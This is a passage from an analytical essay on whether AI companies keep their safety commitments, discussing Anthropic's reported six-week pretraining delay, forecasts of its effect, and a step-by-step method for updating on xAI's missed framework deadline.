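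These laws will change the form lapses take. In California, a company breaks the law if it violates its framework, but may not if it first rewrites the framework and explains why. Companies that expect trouble with a rule therefore have a new reason to amend it early or to write it vaguely from the start. Plain breaches will probably become rarer and revisions more common, so a fall in breaches would not necessarily mean that companies had become more careful. The duty to give reasons helps outsiders judge a revision, because they can compare the stated reason with what the company does next.

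### Has anyone kept a promise when it was expensive?

A company gives up little by calling for caution. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers in favour of a global slowdown, and within the same fortnight both released flagship models and filed to sell shares (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). A company might have done this whether or not it meant what it published.

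In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the call in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and by November it had started working with them. It kept this promise even though such evaluators can see commercial secrets and embarrassing mistakes.

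On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports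 that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei cites no earlier pledge that required the delay. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to demand a higher standard before training its next models, and that it had acted "proactively". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic's policy may still have played a part. The company had declared a threshold met earlier that month, and since February it had promised to delay development under certain conditions that depend on its leaders' judgement. Those conditions are so vague that an outsider cannot easily tell whether the delay kept that promise or went beyond it.

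The delay probably had a smaller effect than its six-week length suggests. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both the delay and the waiting periods that Amodei discussed in the same essay. During these periods, a company would not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days "as an experiment". The table gives the median results from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

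| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new frontier model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up for every new frontier model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
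| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Even so, every two or three weeks of delay to the training run would push back dangerous capabilities by only about a day. The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The forecasters favour pausing AI research as soon as possible, which may incline them to find a short delay inadequate, but they call the 14-day wait "non-negligible". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher and says the inadequacy of the 14 days nearly leaves him speechless.

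Investors did not seem to expect the announcement to be expensive either. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Reuters figures cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or that six weeks hardly mattered. Either way, a company that cared only about its share price would have had no reason to regret the decision.

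A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more suspicious, asking whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. That is somewhat plausible because Anthropic employees have already resigned in public, but few employees may know the original training schedule.

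The delay is therefore modest evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts in the near term and sometimes does not. January offers a better test than November did, because waiting longer would be expensive if the security work is unfinished by then and a competitor has just released a stronger model. Anthropic has said publicly that it might wait longer in that situation.

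### How to record a lapse and update on it

Analysts can avoid some of the mistakes made over treaties by writing things down in a fixed order.

1. Save the exact promise, with its date and version, before the company has to act on it.
2. Name the major defection that the lapse might foreshadow, give it a deadline, and estimate its probability without the lapse.
3. Record what the company did, how it explained itself, and whether it corrected the lapse. Note whether it broke a working rule, or broke or rewrote the core promise.
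4. Estimate how often companies that will keep the core promise commit the same lapse, and how often the others do. Include companies that met the deadline.
5. Update once for each cause, since several lapses may come from the same one.
6. Write down what future conduct would change the estimate, and record promises kept as carefully as promises broken.

xAI's missed deadline can serve as an example. Suppose an analyst in September 2025 feared that by the end of 2027 xAI would release a model that its own framework treated as too dangerous, and put the chance at 20 per cent before considering the deadline. The lapse was lateness with a working rule. xAI let the date pass without explanation, then corrected the lapse a little over three months later.

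Missing such a deadline was common. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments and METR counted 12 with published frameworks, which leaves about 40 per cent without one. The analyst might use 40 per cent as the chance that a company that will keep its core promise misses the deadline, and guess 70 per cent for a company that will break it. The likelihood ratio is then 70 divided by 40, or 1.75, and a missed deadline raises the estimated chance that a company will break its core promise from 20 to about 30 per cent.

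The correction should lower the estimate again. If 80 per cent of the companies that will keep their core promise would publish the missing framework within a few months, and 60 per cent of the others would, the ratio is 0.75 and the estimate falls to about 25 per cent. The release of Grok 4 before the framework was ready barely changes the estimate, because the same haste probably explains both the release and the missing framework. Except for the 40 per cent, these numbers are guesses, and an analyst who started with higher or lower trust in xAI would reach a different estimate.

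The analyst would then watch for conduct that is much less likely from a hurried but honest company. If xAI's tests put a new model over one of its thresholds and the company raised the threshold the same month, the estimate should rise far more than it did for the missed deadline. If xAI instead held the model back while competitors released theirs, the estimate should fall well below 20 per cent.
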